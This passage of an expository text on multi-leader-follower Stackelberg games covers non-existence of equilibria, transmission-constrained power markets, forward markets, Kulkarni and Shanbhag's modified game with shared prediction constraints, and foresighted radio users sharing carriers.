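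Caruso, Ceparano and Quartieri (2026), in *A characterization of subgame perfect equilibria in single-leader multi-follower games*, use a slight variant of the example to show that this can happen even when choices are bounded and the follower's best response is unique. Those conditions would guarantee a single leader a best choice, and they guarantee each leader here a best response, but the leaders' best responses must also be consistent with one another. The standard existence theorem, as Hori, Okuno and Fukuda (2026) state it in *A Regularized Nikaido–Isoda Function Approach to Multi-Leader–Follower Games*, therefore also requires each player's cost to be convex in its own choice. Convexity rules out a cost that rises and then falls, which could lead the player to choose either side of the peak.

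Leader 1's cost is convex because the follower's response is a convex function and enters with a plus sign. The same function enters leader 2's cost with a minus sign, so its kink becomes a peak in that cost when the total is 1. Leader 1 always brings the total to 1, which is the worst point for leader 2. Leader 2 can then lower its cost with even a small change, so the game has no local equilibrium either.

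Randomizing solves the problem. If leader 2 chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, leader 1's expected cost is 1/2 whatever leader 1 chooses. Leader 1 can then choose 1/2, which makes leader 2 indifferent between 0 and 1. But a power producer may be reluctant to decide at random whether to run its plant.

### A thin line between two towns

Limits on transmission can cause the same problem. Suppose two towns each have one producer with zero costs, and the price in each town is 12 minus the power used there. A line between the towns can carry up to 0.6 units. After the producers choose their outputs, the grid operator sends power to the town with the higher price until the prices are equal or the line is full.

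With a large enough line, the two towns would form a single market. Each producer would make 8 units, the price would be 4, and each would earn 32. With the thin line, a producer can earn more by cutting its output to 5.7. The line then fills up and brings in only 0.6 units, so the local price rises to 5.7 and the producer earns 32.49.

The other producer's best response to an output of 5.7 is 6.9. The best response to 6.9 is 8.1, and the best response to 8.1 is 5.7, so producers who take turns adjusting cycle through these three outputs. No pair of outputs is an equilibrium if the line's capacity is positive but below about 0.69. A producer's payoff has two peaks, one where it competes with imports and one where it lets the line fill up and exploits the remaining buyers.

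Como, Fagnani and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibria in Network-Constrained Markets with a System Operator*, report the same incentive in models where producers offer whole supply schedules, and note that these models may have no equilibrium. In their own model, the operator and the producers choose simultaneously. They prove that this game has a pure Nash equilibrium under standard concavity assumptions.

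In the two-town example, however, moving at the same time removes the competition. Each producer takes the flow on the line as fixed, so it behaves like a monopolist, makes 6 units and earns 36. The price is 6 in both towns, so the operator has no reason to move power between them. This is the equilibrium however large the line is. With a large line, producers who anticipated the operator's response would bring the price down to 4.

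### Output games with several leaders

It is easier to prove that an equilibrium exists if the follower's response doesn't create a hump in the leaders' costs. In *A multiple leader Stackelberg model and analysis*, Sherali (1984) studies leaders who choose their outputs before a group of followers choose theirs. Kulkarni and Shanbhag report that Sherali proved there is exactly one equilibrium when the leaders have identical costs, and that DeMiguel and Xu later extended the result to uncertain prices.

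Suppose three firms with zero costs face the price $12 - Q$, and firms 1 and 2 lead. Firm 3 responds with $(12 - x_1 - x_2)/2$, which is also the resulting price, so leader 1 earns

$$\tfrac12 x_1(12 - x_1 - x_2).$$

This is half the profit it would earn in the Cournot duopoly, so its best response is still $6 - x_2/2$, and each leader produces 4. The follower stops producing only when the leaders' total reaches 12, where the price is zero, so neither leader wants to be near that kink.

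| | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody leads | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 9, 9, 9 |
| Firm 1 leads | 6, 2, 2 | 2 | 12, 4, 4 |
| Firms 1 and 2 lead | 4, 4, 2 | 2 | 8, 8, 4 |

Two leaders each earn less than they would if nobody led. A single leader could secure its Nash profit by choosing its Nash output, but firm 1 can't because firm 2 is producing 4 instead of 3. Firm 1 still does better by leading, since its profit would fall from 8 to 4 if it became a follower while firm 2 led.

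With $N$ leaders and $n$ followers in this market, the leaders earn more than at the Nash equilibrium only if $n$ exceeds $N^2 - 1$. A single leader gains with any number of followers, but two leaders need at least four and three leaders need at least nine.

There may be more than one equilibrium if the follower has limited capacity. If firm 3 can make at most 2.5 units, the outputs 4, 4 and 2 are still an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, the leaders produce about 3.17 each, firm 3 produces its full 2.5, and each leader earns about 10. Neither leader can move from the first equilibrium to the second alone. If one leader cut its output enough for firm 3 to expand to its limit, that leader would earn at most 7.56.

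### Selling power in advance

In electricity markets, the same firm may lead at one time and follow at another. *Cournot competition, forward markets and efficiency* (Allaz and Vila, 1993) studies two identical firms that can sell part of their output in a forward market before choosing how much to produce.

Suppose the price is again $12 - Q$ and production is free. A firm that has sold $x_i$ units forward no longer loses money on those units when the final price falls. It therefore chooses its output $z_i$ to maximise $(12 - z_1 - z_2)(z_i - x_i)$, which leads to

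$$z_1 = \frac{12 + 2x_1 - x_2}{3}, \qquad \text{price} = \frac{12 - x_1 - x_2}{3}.$$

For each unit firm 1 sells forward, its own output rises by 2/3 and its rival's falls by 1/3. Buyers foresee the final price and won't pay more than that in advance, so firm 1's total profit is the final price times its output $z_1$. This profit is concave in $x_1$ and reaches its maximum at $x_1 = (12 - x_2)/4$.

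| Forward sales | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 4 | 16, 16 |
| 3, 0 | 6, 3 | 3 | 18, 9 |
| 2.4, 2.4 | 4.8, 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.5, 11.5 |

If only firm 1 can sell forward, it reaches exactly the Stackelberg outcome of the duopoly. If both firms can, both do, and each earns less than it would without a forward market. The outputs in the last row also appeared in the duopoly when each firm wrongly expected the other to cut its output in response. Here, each firm's later output does respond to the other's forward sales.

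Buyers gain from the lower price, but this benefit may depend on the firms' capacity. Kulkarni and Shanbhag cite work by Murphy and Smeers in which firms also choose their capacities. That game has an equilibrium, but the forward market doesn't necessarily bring the benefits that Allaz and Vila found. *When Nash Meets Stackelberg* (2019) lists further existence results by Ralph and Smeers and by Hu and Ralph for specialised electricity models.

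### Respecting the other leaders' predictions

To get a more general result, Kulkarni and Shanbhag change the game. They describe each leader as choosing both an action $x_i$ and a prediction $y_i$ of the followers' response. Leader $i$ must keep only its own prediction correct in the original game, but in the modified game it may choose only actions that keep every leader's prediction correct. All the leaders then face the same constraint, just as users of a link share its capacity limit.

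The existence proof uses a potential function, a single function $\pi(x, y)$ that changes by the same amount as a leader's cost whenever that leader alone changes its action and prediction. If each leader's cost depends only on its own action and prediction, the sum of the costs is a potential function. Kulkarni and Shanbhag find that the leaders' costs have a potential function in all the applications they survey.

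Let $F$ be the set of all combinations of actions and predictions in which every prediction is correct, and suppose $(x, y)$ minimises $\pi$ over $F$. If it weren't an equilibrium of the modified game, some leader $i$ could lower its cost by switching to another permitted pair $(x_i', y_i')$. Because the constraint is shared, the new combination would also lie in $F$. Because $\pi$ is a potential function,

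$$\pi(x_i', x_{-i}, y_i', y_{-i}) - \pi(x, y) = C_i(x_i', y_i', x_{-i}) - C_i(x_i, y_i, x_{-i}) < 0,$$

which contradicts the choice of $(x, y)$ as the minimiser.

An equilibrium therefore exists whenever $\pi$ has a minimum on $F$, for example when costs are continuous and $F$ is nonempty and compact. The leaders' problems don't have to be convex. The proof fails for the original game because one leader's change can make another leader's prediction wrong. The new combination then lies outside $F$, where $\pi$ may be lower than its minimum on $F$.

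In Pang and Fukushima's example, the potential function is

$$\pi = \tfrac12 x_1 + y_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - y_2.$$

Both predictions are correct everywhere in $F$, so $y_1 = y_2$ and $\pi$ reduces to $(x_1 - x_2)/2$. Its minimum is at $x = (0, 1)$, where the follower supplies nothing. This point is an equilibrium of the modified game.

### What holds the second leader in place

Leader 1's cost at this point is 0, the lowest it can be. Leader 2's cost is $-1/2$, and in the original game leader 2 would lower it to $-1$ by switching to $x_2 = 0$. In the modified game it can't, because leader 1 has predicted $y_1 = 0$, and with $x_1 = 0$ the only action that keeps this prediction correct is $x_2 = 1$. Kulkarni and Shanbhag note that leader 2 stays there only because the added constraint leaves it no other choice.

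The same constraint produces many other equilibria. At any point where $x_1 + x_2$ is below 1, changing either action alone would change the follower's response and make the other leader's prediction wrong. Neither leader is therefore allowed to change its action, so every such point is an equilibrium of the modified game. At $(0, 0)$, for instance, leader 1 pays 1 for backup power. Supplying power itself would cost half as much, but the constraint forbids it.

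A similar objection has come up in power markets. Como and colleagues cite criticism of models that require each producer to keep the flow on every line within the line's limit. The critics say these models treat producers as if they weren't allowed to contribute to congestion, which replaces their real interaction with an outside rule. Others have defended such models by pointing to a market operator who cuts quantities when a line is overloaded. This defence works for a line, which has a physical limit, but it is harder to see who would stop a producer from making its rival's forecast wrong.

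Kulkarni and Shanbhag offer the modified game either as an alternative model or as a step toward existence results for the original. Every equilibrium of the original game is also an equilibrium of the modified one, because the modification only removes options that a leader could switch to. The converse holds if the leaders' problems are convex and every leader's Lagrange multipliers are zero on the extra constraints, which apply to the other leaders' predictions. For non-convex problems, Kulkarni and Shanbhag prove a corresponding result only for points that satisfy the leaders' first-order conditions.

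Even when the original game has an equilibrium, minimising the potential function can select a different one. Kulkarni and Shanbhag calculate both for Sherali's game. With two leaders, one follower and zero costs, the leaders produce 4 units each in the original equilibrium. The potential function is lowest when they produce 6 each, which drives the price and everyone's earnings to zero. Neither leader may cut its output, because the follower would then start producing and the other leader's prediction that the follower produces nothing would be wrong. If each firm has a production cost of half the square of its output, the two solutions are much closer, with each leader producing 2.67 units in the original equilibrium and 3 at the minimum.

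In the zero-cost game, a different potential function finds the original equilibrium. If the follower's response is first substituted into the leaders' profits, each leader's change in profit matches the change in

$$\tfrac12\left(12(x_1 + x_2) - x_1^2 - x_2^2 - x_1x_2\right)$$

as long as total output stays below 12. This function is highest at 4 and 4. The potential function on $F$ has its minimum elsewhere because it credits each leader with the benefit that the other leader gets when the follower cuts back.

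### Leaders who want the same from the followers

The original game is easier to solve if the leaders agree about what they want the followers to do. In *An Existence Result for Hierarchical Stackelberg v/s Stackelberg Games* (2014), Kulkarni and Shanbhag study leaders whose costs have two parts. One part depends only on the leaders' actions and has a potential function, while the other depends on the followers' response and is the same for every leader. If the leaders are pessimistic, any minimum of the sum of the potential function and the worst-case common cost is an equilibrium, even without the extra constraint on predictions.

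If leader 2 in Pang and Fukushima's example had to pay for backup power as leader 1 does, its cost would be $-x_2/2 + y$. It would choose $x_2 = 1$ whatever leader 1 did, and leader 1 would choose 0. The point $(0, 1)$ would then be an equilibrium of the original game because leader 2 would prefer to stay there.

Caruso and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind. They assume that leader $i$'s payoff has the form

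$$w_i\, p(x, y) + h_i(x_{-i}),$$

where $w_i$ is a positive weight, $p$ is the same for all leaders, and $h_i$ depends only on the other leaders' actions. The proof imagines a single leader who controls all the $x_i$ and receives $p$. If this leader can't raise $p$ by changing the whole list of actions, no real leader can raise its own payoff by changing one of them. Each follower response is part of a plan that covers all the leaders' possible actions, so the followers still respond when a leader deviates.

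A subgame perfect equilibrium then exists if the choice sets are compact, $p$ is continuous, and the followers' game meets continuity and convexity conditions like those in the theorem for followers who share a limit. This holds even if the followers have several equilibria. But this form excludes the original Pang–Fukushima game, where one leader wants more backup power and the other wants less.

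Caruso and colleagues also point out that optimistic and pessimistic equilibria generally have no connection with subgame perfect equilibria when there are several leaders. If the followers have more than one equilibrium, two optimistic leaders may each count on a different one, and at least one of them will be wrong, a conflict that can't arise with a single optimistic leader.

Other recent work focuses on finding equilibria. Hori and colleagues add a penalty to each leader's cost that reflects how much the followers could still gain by changing their actions. This turns the two-level game into an ordinary Nash game with smooth costs, whose equilibria they relate to those of the original. Their method requires neither derivatives of the followers' costs nor convexity of the followers' problems. *Mobility-as-a-service (MaaS) system as a multi-leader-multi-follower game* (2026) combines the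 leaders' and followers' problems in a transport market into a single set of conditions. It proves that a solution exists for any wholesale price of transport services, though there is generally more than one.

### When every radio user is foresighted

If every player leads and treats the others' actions as fixed, no player has a follower to anticipate, and the outcome is the Nash equilibrium. Ren, Wong and Hou (2011) make this point in *Self-Optimized OFDMA via Multiple Stackelberg Leader Equilibrium* for radio users who share many narrow carriers. Foresight then helps only if the users cooperate or form beliefs about how the others will respond.

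Su and van der Schaar suggest that the foresighted users could bargain for an outcome that gives each of them at least its Nash rate, while any myopic users kept water-filling. A coordinator could find such an outcome by maximising a weighted sum of the foresighted users' rates. In the first two-bin example, two foresighted users could agree to keep to their own quiet bins, although each would still have an incentive to put a little power in the other's.

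Ren and colleagues look for an outcome that needs no coordinator. In their ideal version of an "all-Stackelberg-leader equilibrium", every user correctly anticipates how all the other foresighted users will respond, but they don't know whether users could ever reach it. In their practical version, each user believes that the others are myopic. It assumes that each extra unit of power it puts in a bin lowers the interference there by

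$$\sqrt{\frac{c}{2c + p}},$$

where $c$ is the noise plus interference it measures in the bin and $p$ is its own power there. All users can then adjust at the same time, using only measurements from their own channels. In simulations, their total rate came very close to that of a near-optimal centralised method. Ren and colleagues give a condition under which the equilibrium is unique, which requires interference to respond only weakly to a user's own power.

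Such beliefs can keep the two users in the first example in separate bins without an agreement. Suppose each believes, as the single leader correctly did, that every unit of power it moves between bins changes the interference in each bin by a quarter of a unit. User 1 then expects that moving back into bin 1 would push its rival into bin 2, so it stays out of bin 1. User 2 stays out of bin 2 for the same reason. The rival wouldn't respond to a small move, but neither user finds this out while both stay where they are.

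When both users have the same quiet bin, the same belief leads each to put 6.6 units of power there instead of 6. Each user's rate drops from 2.059 bits at the Nash equilibrium to 2.015.
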